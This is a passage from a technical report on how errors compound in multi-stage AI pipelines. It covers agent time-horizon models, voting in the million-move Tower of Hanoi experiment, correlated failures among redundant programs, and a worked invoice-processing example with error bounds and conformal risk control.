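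The method was good at ranking situations by how much the error would change the final answer. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured changes, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.47 for a formula that ignored the steps in between. It was much less useful for predicting the size of a change. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.23 on average, barely better than the simpler formula's 0.25. A designer could use it to decide which agent to check first, but not to estimate how many wrong answers would reach customers.

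The researchers used a related calculation to choose one agent to receive retrieved documents. Compared with no retrieval, this raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average and used 16% more tokens. Giving the documents to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens, and the results were slightly better on Qwen3.5-9B but slightly worse on Qwen3.5-122B. These questions contained no planted errors, so the gain shows the general value of evidence, not how well an agent with documents would correct a false message.

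### Well-formed output with missing evidence

Some pipelines check only whether an output has the right format. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, tested whether such a check would reveal a loss of evidence. The test used 60 cases based on consumer complaints about financial companies. GLM-5.2 processed them in three stages: a decision, an audit of that decision and an escalation stage for handling problems. Each case appeared once with its evidence intact and three more times with it over-compressed, partly missing or contradictory.

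Decisions followed the required format more often when the evidence was damaged. The share rose from 51% with intact evidence to 85% with compressed evidence, 58% with missing evidence and 79% with contradictory evidence, though the increase for missing evidence was small enough to be chance. The success rate fell from 51% with intact evidence to zero in all three damaged conditions.

Bad evidence may not improve formatting in general. Only about half of the outputs were well formed with intact evidence, which left a lot of room for improvement, and a shorter case may be easier to format.

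The zero also needs careful interpretation because GLM-5.2 was judging its own work. An output counted as successful if it was well formed and the model had marked its judgement as valid, which it never did when the evidence was damaged. The output therefore contained a warning, but software that checked only the format would have missed it.

In the later stages, all 141 well-formed audits of cases with damaged evidence flagged the damage, but none of the 112 well-formed escalation outputs recorded a recovery. Rahman did not test whether retrieving the original evidence would have helped. If that evidence is no longer available, abstaining may be the system's best option, but this scoring would still have counted it as a failure.

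### Noticing an error and repairing it

Errors that arise naturally can also persist after an agent has noticed them. In 31% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs in which agents repaired their mistakes and succeeded. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 others the fault was in a plan or rule that the agent would probably have followed again.

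*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) gives a more encouraging example from real laboratory work. A team of AI agents and a person ran X-ray experiments, and the researchers traced who introduced, noticed and fixed each corrected error. Two or more participants were involved in 59% to 68% of the corrections, depending on the experiment, and several AI agents in 40% to 55%. These figures cover only corrected errors, so they don't measure how many the team missed.

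The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. In one case, the person noticed that the measurement positions all fell on a 0.05 mm grid, although the settings allowed steps as small as 0.01 mm. An agent then found the fault in the program and corrected it.

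## Long tasks and the million-move Tower of Hanoi: when voting removes errors

In the previous section's arithmetic chains, which had at most seven stages, one planted error could spoil every later stage. But in November 2025, researchers reported that a small language model had solved a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. They chose each move by a vote among the model's repeated answers, which removes random errors but can make consistent ones worse.

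### The argument that long outputs must fail

In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model never recovers. An answer of n tokens then has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of being right. If e is one in 1,000, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is almost never right.

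This is the formula pⁿ from the start of the report, with the same assumptions. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to reach a more hopeful conclusion. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps at which its success rate falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate per step can complete a 69-step task about half the time. At 99.9% accuracy, it can manage 693 steps with the same success rate, and at 99.99%, about 6,900. The rise from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times as long, even though it looks like almost no progress on a test of single steps.

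The formula alone is therefore no reason to expect long outputs to fail. They fail if the error rate stays the same as models improve and nothing repairs the errors, and both conditions can be tested.

### A half-life for AI agents

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that human working time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The 50% horizon, T₅₀, is then a half-life, and the chance of success on a task of length t is

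P(success) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks. To succeed 80% of the time, it would have to be limited to tasks about a third as long as its half-life, since ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) is 0.32. For 99%, the limit would be about a seventieth of the half-life, or less than a minute.

The model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of about a quarter is close to the third that the model predicts, given the noise in the data. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many necessary subtasks and that agents rarely recover from failing one. LeCun made essentially the same argument about tokens rather than minutes.

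People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though he also noted that pooling people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

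### Newer agents depart from the constant rate

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis of METR's data had added a second parameter, k, which lets the failure rate change with length:

P(success) = 0.5^((t / T₅₀)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as tasks get longer if k is below 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, while people had a k of about 0.37.

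The table compares four agents' 80% horizons with the values each version of the formula predicts from their 50% horizons. The figures for the three newer agents come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copied them from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Predicted with a constant rate | Predicted with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 9 min |
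| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 min | 95 min | 44 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 min | 114 min | 54 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 min | 232 min | 109 min |

A falling failure rate fits the results of all three newer agents better than a constant rate does. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, well below Ord's original figure of a third.

Both horizons, however, are estimates from a curve that METR fits to each agent's results, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. METR (2026) found that the curve is very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks. When it changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that every attempt at a task under 15 minutes succeeded, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours, which brought the ratio of the 80% horizon to the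 50% horizon back close to a quarter. Much of the departure from a constant rate thus comes from a strong agent sometimes failing at tasks that take a person a few minutes.

Noise in the task lengths also affects these figures. METR's rough correction for it gives 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, so the second is about a sixth of the first.

METR's data can't establish what Ord's title suggests, that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, so the falling failure rate comes from comparing short tasks with long ones. The rate could also fall because some tasks are harder per minute than others. The hard ones would account for most failures at every length, and the success rate would level off among the rest.

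There is good evidence for such a mixture. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which are near its 50% horizon. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If only task length mattered, fewer than one task in ten would have had the same result across six attempts. Running GPT-5 again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

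Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the systems failed at a constant rate per minute of human time, difficulty would also rise steadily between 2 and 30 minutes.

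These models are of little use for a pipeline that has to be right 99% of the time, because their estimates differ so much. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the constant rate gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while k = 0.6 gives less than 40 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the version with k, but gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort them.

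### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A model's error rate can also rise as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs neither planning nor outside knowledge. They gave the model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in this first test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error when it answered without reasoning first.

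The researchers then changed the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. Models without reasoning became less accurate as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect on turn 100 when the record was correct, but also got worse when it contained errors. Language models learn to continue text in the way it began, so a record full of wrong sums probably makes another wrong sum more likely.

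The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Deleting the earlier turns also helped the models without reasoning. LeCun's assumption of a constant error rate was too optimistic for some models, but developers could remove the cause of the rising errors.

Reasoning also let models do much longer tasks in one go. When Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. If every addition had to be right, GPT-5 made about one error per 10,000 additions. Both models are now old, and a running sum is a very simple task, so these figures are better evidence that reasoning helps than of what current models can do.

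### Consistency has risen less than accuracy

Agents have become more accurate without becoming much more predictable from one run to the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and τ-bench, which supplied 26 customer-service tasks whose answers earlier researchers had checked.

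If a model succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

Five successes in five attempts score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Average consistency across the tasks remained low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on it across both benchmarks. An overall reliability score, which also covers rephrased instructions, technical faults and the accuracy of a model's stated confidence, rose moderately on τ-bench over the two years and barely on GAIA.

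The formula makes progress look slower than it is, because five failures in five attempts also score 1. If a model goes from never solving a task to solving it four times in five, its score falls from 1 to 0.36, although it has become far more useful. This may partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models' runs vary more because these models know more ways to solve a task. Both explanations could be true.

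If a model solves a task four times in five, a pipeline that allows only one attempt will still fail about one time in five. Voting over several runs can remove these failures when they vary from run to run and the right answer is the most common one.

### A million moves, one call at a time

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 10 disks take 1,023 moves and 20 disks take 1,048,575. In 2025, researchers asked leading models to write out whole solutions. The models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate then dropped to zero as disks were added.

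MAKER, the system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning. The prompt contained a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model had to give the next move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next call. Since the prompt included no moves before the previous one, old mistakes couldn't make new ones more likely in the way that Sinha and colleagues observed.

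MAKER discarded any reply that had the wrong format or was longer than 750 tokens, and asked again. About 10% of replies over 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly one in 1,000 shorter ones. Each remaining reply counted as a vote, and the system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other answer. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

### How a small lead removes almost every error

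Suppose a move has only two possible answers, and each vote is independently right with probability p. Voting continues until one answer leads by k. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The first sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones and the second contains k more wrong ones, so their probabilities are in the ratio p^k to (1 − p)^k. This holds for every such pair, which gives

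P(right answer wins) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The table applies the formula to all 1,048,575 moves for a model that is right 99% of the time. A lead of one means accepting the first reply.

| Lead required | Error rate per move | Expected errors in the whole task | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
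| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long would need a lead of five instead of four for the same chance of success. Most moves need only the minimum number of votes. With a lead of four, the system would use about 4.1 votes per move, or 4.3 million in all. GPT-4.1-mini's actual error rate was closer to one in 1,000, and at that rate a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect solution.

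Voting on larger pieces of work would be far less efficient. If each reply had to contain 100 moves, and the model was 99% accurate on each move, only 37% of the replies would be entirely right. The wrong replies would rarely match one another, so voting could still find the right answer, but the number of replies needed would rise exponentially with the number of moves in each.

The experiment refutes the idea that a system built from models with a fixed error rate must fail at long tasks. The formula (1 − e)ⁿ still applies, but e is now the error rate after voting. The experiment doesn't refute LeCun's argument about a single long answer, because MAKER didn't generate one.

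### Some moves were harder than others

The calculation assumes that every move is equally difficult and that errors are independent. Before the full run, the researchers tested GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. They took this as a sign that the errors were independent, but the evidence is weak. At an error rate of about one in 1,000, independent errors would produce a double failure in only about one such test in a hundred, and the sample could easily have missed a few unusually hard moves among the million.

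Such moves appeared in the full run. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two moves. The number was much higher when the researchers included very long replies and used a program to repair badly formatted ones, and it fell when they discarded those replies. A formatting error was often a sign that the reasoning had gone wrong too, so repairing the format removed that warning and kept the bad answer.

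One move needed 18 rounds of voting before an answer was far enough ahead to win. That answer was correct, but the researchers found no apparent reason why a few moves were so much harder than the rest.

### What the puzzle supplied

The Tower of Hanoi made voting easy in several ways. The researchers supplied a procedure that works for any even number of disks, so the model never had to devise a plan. A short list describes the position of the disks exactly, and each call needed no history beyond that list and the previous move. Each step was so small that the model nearly always got it right. Correct replies to the same step were identical, so a simple program could count the votes.

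An ordinary computer program could have solved the whole puzzle instantly. The researchers acknowledge this and say they chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out clear instructions for a very long time. They treat the insight needed to find a strategy as a separate ability and mostly leave it to future work, though they report promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

Work with images usually lacks some of these advantages. If MAKER had begun with a photograph of the pegs and a model had overlooked the smallest disk, the system could have voted on every later move, made no further errors, and still solved the wrong puzzle. Counting boxes on a shelf is a small step, and its answers are easy to compare, but no procedure guarantees that the model will notice a box behind another one.

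### When more votes favour the wrong answer

Voting makes the more likely answer win, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model reads a smudged 7 correctly 40% of the time and as a 2 the other 60%. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right answer wins only 23% of the time. With a lead of ten, it wins less than 2% of the time.

One such step is enough to spoil a long task. If one move in the million had these odds, the chance of a perfect solution with a lead of three would be at most 23%, even if every other move were correct. Raising the lead to four would make the other moves safer but lower this limit to 16%. A designer therefore has to look for individual bad steps, because average accuracy doesn't reveal them.

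The right answer can win a vote without a majority. If a model counts 12 boxes correctly 40% of the time and otherwise answers 11 or 13 equally often, 12 is the most common answer and will usually win. Voting fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one, as with the Go-board model that kept answering 49.

Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote only slightly increased the number of additions a model could do in one go. They took the vote on the final total, whereas in MAKER there was a vote on every step. A long calculation gave the model so many chances to make an error that few of the totals were right.

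### From unreliable components to 27 programs

Engineers used redundancy to make machines more reliable long before language models. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes fail at random. The machine carries each signal on several lines and repeatedly takes a majority vote among them. A majority of three lines is wrong much less often than a single line, as with the plate reader whose errors were random. The parts that do the voting can fail too, so the method works only if each part's error rate is low enough.

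Random hardware faults can be close to independent, but every copy of a program has the same bugs. Engineers therefore proposed having separate teams write different programs for the same job and taking a vote among the programs' outputs.

In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simulated missile-defence system, working separately from the same specification. The researchers ran all the versions on a million test cases. Each program was very reliable, but several of them failed on the same case far more often than if their failures had been independent.

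Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation the year before. Even if teams work entirely separately, some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. The chance that two separately written programs both fail is then the average of θ² over all inputs, which equals

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

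The first term is the result for independent failures, and the second is the increase caused by uneven difficulty. Uneven difficulty alone can produce the tenfold excess in the earlier example of one model checking another. If 90% of images are easy for every model and each model misreads the other 10% half the time, each model has an overall error rate of 5%, and two models both fail on the same 2.5% of images even though neither influences the other.

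Shared training data or a shared prompt can make this worse, because two models may then have the same wrong tendencies as well as the same hard inputs. If two models gave the same answer in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, as in the comparison that Reid and colleagues cite, they would give matching wrong answers on 1.5% of all images in this example, and comparing their answers wouldn't reveal those errors. The 60% rate could well be different for images, but Humanity's First Exam found that models tend to fail on the same pictures.

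### Three models reading the same page

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured how much voting helps and how much models' errors overlap in a small visual pipeline that looks up official hazard warnings for chemicals. One agent finds the substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, a second turns the page into images, and a third reads the warning codes from the images.

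The researchers replaced the third agent with three models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and kept each code that a majority reported. Each model read saved pages for nine substances ten times. An answer was correct only if it contained exactly the right codes.

GPT-5-mini made no mistakes, while Gemini failed in 7 runs and Qwen in 30. The vote corrected 36 of these 37 failures. In the remaining run, a server error had removed Gemini's reply, so the system kept a code only if both GPT-5-mini and Qwen reported it. Qwen omitted one code, and the system dropped it.

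Voting therefore protected the system from its weakest model, but it did no better than GPT-5-mini alone. From the models' separate results, the researchers estimated a failure rate of 3.6% to 6.2% for the voting system and 0.05% to 3.6% for GPT-5-mini. Neither estimate is precise because so few substances were tested. When the researchers treated each substance as one test instead of ten, the ranges overlapped, so the results don't establish whether voting or GPT-5-mini alone would do better on other substances.

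The overlap between errors was also hard to measure. If Gemini and Qwen had failed independently, they should have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. This is weak evidence that their errors were unrelated, because all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others. If one substance for Gemini and three for Qwen had been chosen at random from the seven with several warning codes, there would still have been a 57% chance of no overlap.

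The rule for combining answers needs testing as well. Let v be its failure rate and a the chance that enough models fail to spoil the vote. The system's failure rate is then

v + (1 − v) × a

Adding more models cannot bring the system's failure rate below v, the failure rate of the voting step. If voting failed 5% of the time, the system's estimated failure rate would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%. That would remove most of its advantage over Gemini alone, which has a failure rate of 8.2% to 12.6%.

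Extra readers also can't repair an error that all of them receive. Tunctürk and colleagues make this point about copies of a pipeline's last stage, but their experiment didn't test it because they gave the readers saved pages known to be right. Suppose the first agent opens the page for the wrong substance in 2% of cases. Whether there were three perfect readers or thirty, they would all agree on the wrong warnings in those cases. Comparing the substance's name on the page with the name in the request could catch the mistake before the readers start.

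## Bounding the error of an invoice pipeline: a worked example

A company that pays invoices automatically can work out how many errors to expect and limit what they cost, even though it can't make every stage perfect. The company in this example, its error rates and its costs are invented. Results from real systems are cited.

The company receives 10,000 invoices a month as scans or photographs. A vision-language model reads the total on each one. A second program finds the matching purchase order, the company's record of what it ordered. A third assigns the cost to an account, such as freight or office supplies, and a fourth pays the supplier. If the model reads $1,250 as $1,280, the later stages will book and pay $1,280 without raising an error.

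### How many clean tests are enough

The company draws 3,000 past invoices at random, and its staff determine the correct output of every stage for each one. Each stage is then tested on correct input, so a misread total doesn't count against the payment program. The payment program makes no errors on the 3,000 invoices.

Its true error rate may still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of n tests in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

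(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%, or 10 invoices a month. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives the exact number needed for 0.1% as 2,995. To show that the program makes at most one error a month, the company would need about 30,000 clean tests, or three months of invoices. A single error during testing raises the number of tests needed for the 0.1% bound to about 4,700. Drug companies use the same rule to bound the rate of side effects that no trial patient had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

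The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Lonkar warns that tests on invoices from one supplier's template are not, because a model that misreads a layout once will probably misread it again. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, measured a similar effect in 13,859 values that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from the text of 800 receipts. Errors clustered by receipt so strongly that the sample gave only as much information as an independent sample about half its size. If invoice errors clustered by supplier to the same degree, 3,000 error-free tests would count as 1,500, and the bound would be 0.2%.

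The reading model does worse than the payment program, getting 60 of the 3,000 totals wrong, or 2%, with an upper bound of about 2.5%. Without a check, the company would pay about 200 wrong totals a month. A 2% error rate may be optimistic, since *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) reports that a reader called LlamaExtractor got 94% of invoice fields right.

### A gate that adds up the line items

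An invoice usually contains enough information to check its own total. The company has the model also read the line items and the tax, and a simple program adds them up. If the sum differs from the total, the invoice goes to a person. In the test, this check catches 54 of the 60 misread totals. The other six pass, a rate of 0.2% of all invoices, or 20 a month.

The gate works because a model that misreads a 5 in the total rarely also misreads the line items in a way that produces the same wrong sum. But the two readings are only partly independent, because the same model takes both from the same page. It could alter a line item to fit the total, as some document readers silently correct misspelled words. The purchase order is a better source because its amount isn't read from an image, but a genuine invoice may differ from it after a partial delivery or a price change.

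A 90% catch rate is also higher than arithmetic checks achieved in a test on real receipts. Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, applied such checks to the output of a small language model trained for the task. Out of every 100 receipts in one collection, the model got 26 at least partly wrong. The checks stopped 12 of those, or 46%, along with three correct ones. The 46% probably understates how well such checks catch misread totals, because it counts errors in any field, including item names, which arithmetic can't check. If the company's gate caught only 46% of its misread totals, 108 a month would get through instead of 20.

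The gate also stops good invoices. Hemmer and colleagues found that 3.5% to 4.5% of correctly labelled receipts failed their checks. The main reason was confusion between commas and decimal points, but some receipts were partly illegible or didn't add up. At a rate of 4%, the company's gate would stop about 390 of the 9,800 correct readings as well as the 180 wrong ones, so fewer than a third of the readings it stopped would be wrong.

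### Adding the stage failure rates

The table gives the test results for the whole chain.

| Stage | Errors in 3,000 tests | Estimated rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the total, after the gate | 6 | 0.2% | 0.39% |
| Matching the purchase order | 3 | 0.1% | 0.26% |
| Assigning the account | 6 | 0.2% | 0.39% |
| Paying | 0 | 0% | 0.10% |

An invoice can go wrong only if at least one stage fails on it. The share of invoices with an error therefore can't exceed the sum of the stage failure rates:

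0.2% + 0.1% + 0.2% + 0% = 0.5%, or 50 invoices a month

This holds however the failures are related. The number of wrong invoices ranges from 20, if the errors overlap as much as possible, to 50, if they all fall on different invoices.

The product formula from the start of the report assumes independence and gives almost the same answer:

1 − (0.998 × 0.999 × 0.998 × 1) = 0.4992%

The two figures differ by about one invoice a year. When failures are rare and independent, they hardly ever coincide, so adding the error rates loses almost no accuracy. The sum becomes useless when error rates are high or chains are long. For 50 stages that each fail 2.2% of the time, the sum is 110%, while the product formula gives 67%.

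Adding the upper bounds instead of the estimates gives about 1.1%, but the company can't be 95% confident in that total. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 20%. Lonkar recommends dividing the 5% among the bounds. With 1.25% for each of the four, the total rises to about 1.4%.

Testing the finished result gives a tighter bound. At most 15 of the 3,000 invoices contained an error from any stage, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.77% on the overall error rate. The company needs the separate figures for each stage to find the weakest one, but it should use the test of the finished result to state the overall rate.

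### A fault tree for uncertain rates

A fault tree shows which combinations of failures cause a bad outcome. For this pipeline it is short:

Wrong invoice = (total misread AND gate misses it) OR wrong order OR wrong account OR payment fault

Probabilities joined by OR can be added, as before, and those joined by AND can be multiplied if the second rate applies to cases where the first failure has already occurred. The gate's miss rate does, because it is calculated only from misread invoices.

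The company can account for uncertainty in the tree by using a range for each rate. The test results are consistent with a misreading rate of 1.6% to 2.5% and a miss rate of 4% to 19%. Multiplying the two low ends gives an escape rate of about 0.07%, and multiplying the two high ends gives about 0.47%.

Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the gate's miss rate. If the misreading rate were known to be 2%, the escape rate would still run from about 0.09% to 0.38%. If the miss rate were known to be 10%, the range would shrink to 0.16% to 0.25%. Only 60 invoices tested the gate, so checking another 3,000 random ones would be an inefficient way to learn more about it. The company could instead collect past misreadings or plant wrong totals, although planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones.

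Tunctürk and colleagues used the same approach for their chemical pipeline. They put a range for each model's failure rate into a Bayesian network, a diagram that links the probabilities of connected events, and calculated the system's failure rate at both ends of those ranges. This works when a worse component can only make the whole system worse. The predicted range of 3.6% to 6.2% overlapped with the 1.2% to 5.0% they estimated directly from the votes. Both ranges came from the same runs, so the comparison checked their consistency but didn't test the prediction on new data.

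The method also includes a term for failures with a shared cause. In the invoice pipeline, an unusual layout could lead the model to skip a line item and pick a subtotal that omits the same item. If all six escapes in the test had causes like this, a better adding program would catch none of them.

### Sending doubtful invoices to people

The company can reduce errors further by letting the system abstain. A separate program gives each reading a confidence score, and any invoice that scores below a chosen threshold goes to a person. The next table shows the trade-off, using invented figures, for the roughly 9,430 invoices that pass the gate.

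| Invoices sent to people | Wrong totals still paid | Extra reviews per extra error prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – |
| 280 | 15 | 56 |
| 940 | 10 | 132 |
| 2,830 | 5 | 378 |

The first reviews prevent the most errors because they cover the least confident readings, which are the most likely to be wrong. *IntroConformal* (2026) found a similar trade-off in vision-language models, which had to withhold more answers to meet stricter error limits.

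Suppose a review costs $5 and a wrong total costs $1,000 on average. Preventing an error costs $660 at the third threshold, which is worthwhile, and $1,890 at the fourth, which isn't. Lonkar gives a general rule. Let q be the probability that a reading is right, r the probability that it is wrong after review, c the cost of a review and L the cost of an error. Review is cheaper on average if

q < 1 − r − c/L

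With these costs and a very small r, the company should review any reading that is less than about 99.5% likely to be right. If an error on a small invoice costs only $100, the threshold drops to about 95%. A single threshold for all invoices therefore wastes reviewers' time on small amounts or lets through too many errors on large ones.

Reviewers make mistakes too, as Waymo's remote agent did. At the third threshold, they see about 190 wrong totals a month, 180 from the gate and 10 from the threshold. If they leave 2% of these uncorrected, about four wrong totals still go out, or 0.04% of all invoices. The sum of stage rates should include the 0.04%, not the 2%.

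*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for systems that try a cheap model first and pass difficult questions to stronger ones. If one model answers 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, its own error rate is 20%, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the system's. Only one model answers each question, so these contributions add up exactly to the system's error rate, and a designer can divide a total error budget among the models. The paper's main tests used a budget of 45%, which is far too loose for payments.

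### Conformal risk control

The company still needs a way to choose the threshold from data. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that does this, with a guarantee that holds for any model and any confidence score. The method extends conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s.

The company labels another n invoices, called the calibration set, and chooses the largest acceptable error rate, α. For any threshold λ, the loss on an invoice is 1 if the system accepts a wrong total and 0 otherwise, so invoices that go to a person count as 0. The method picks the lowest threshold for which

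(wrong totals accepted in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next invoice is wrong. The guarantee is then

E[loss on the next invoice] ≤ α

The probability of accepting a wrong total on the next invoice is therefore at most α, averaged over the random choice of the calibration set and that invoice.

With 3,000 calibration invoices and a target of 0.1%, the threshold may let through at most two wrong totals, since (2 + 1)/3,001 is just under 0.1%. About six would get past the gate, so the threshold has to send at least four of those to people. Assume this requires the third threshold in the table, with 940 reviews and about 10 wrong totals a month. With only 300 calibration invoices, the method would send every invoice to a person, because even with no wrong totals the bound would be 1/301, or about 0.33%, which is above the target.

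The guarantee has three main conditions:

- The calibration invoices and the next one must be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Random draws from one unchanging stream of invoices satisfy this.
- The loss must have an upper limit, and raising the threshold must never increase it. Sending more invoices to people can only reduce the number of wrong totals the system accepts, so the company's loss qualifies.
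- The company must fix the confidence score before calibration. When Gurram fitted a flexible score and its threshold to the same data, the error rate reached 12.7% against a target of 10%.

The error rate among accepted invoices, a measure many companies would prefer, does not meet the second condition. It rises if a higher threshold removes a larger share of the good readings than of the bad ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can miss its target by almost any amount when the loss can rise in this way. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to some of these cases, and other methods control the error rate among accepted items directly.

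### An average, not a promise for each invoice

The company could meet its 0.1% target and still treat some suppliers badly. Suppose 9,500 of its invoices are printed and the system accepts no wrong totals on them, while the other 500 are handwritten and it accepts wrong totals on 2%. That makes 10 errors in 10,000 invoices, which meets the target, but all 10 are on handwritten invoices. Separate thresholds for the two groups would solve this if the company had enough handwritten invoices for calibration.

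The average also covers calibration sets that the company might have drawn but didn't, so if it calibrates only once, it doesn't know whether its own set will keep the error rate within the target. Gurram randomly split the same 800 receipts into calibration and test halves 40 times, with a 10% target for the error rate among accepted values. The error rate averaged 9.6% but exceeded 10% in 19 of the 40 splits.

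A company can require 90% confidence that its own threshold meets the target, but it then has to automate less. In Gurram's test, the share of values accepted automatically fell from 32% to 17% with a method that treats values as independent, and to 6% with a method that allows for errors clustering on the same receipt.

### Evidence from real invoices

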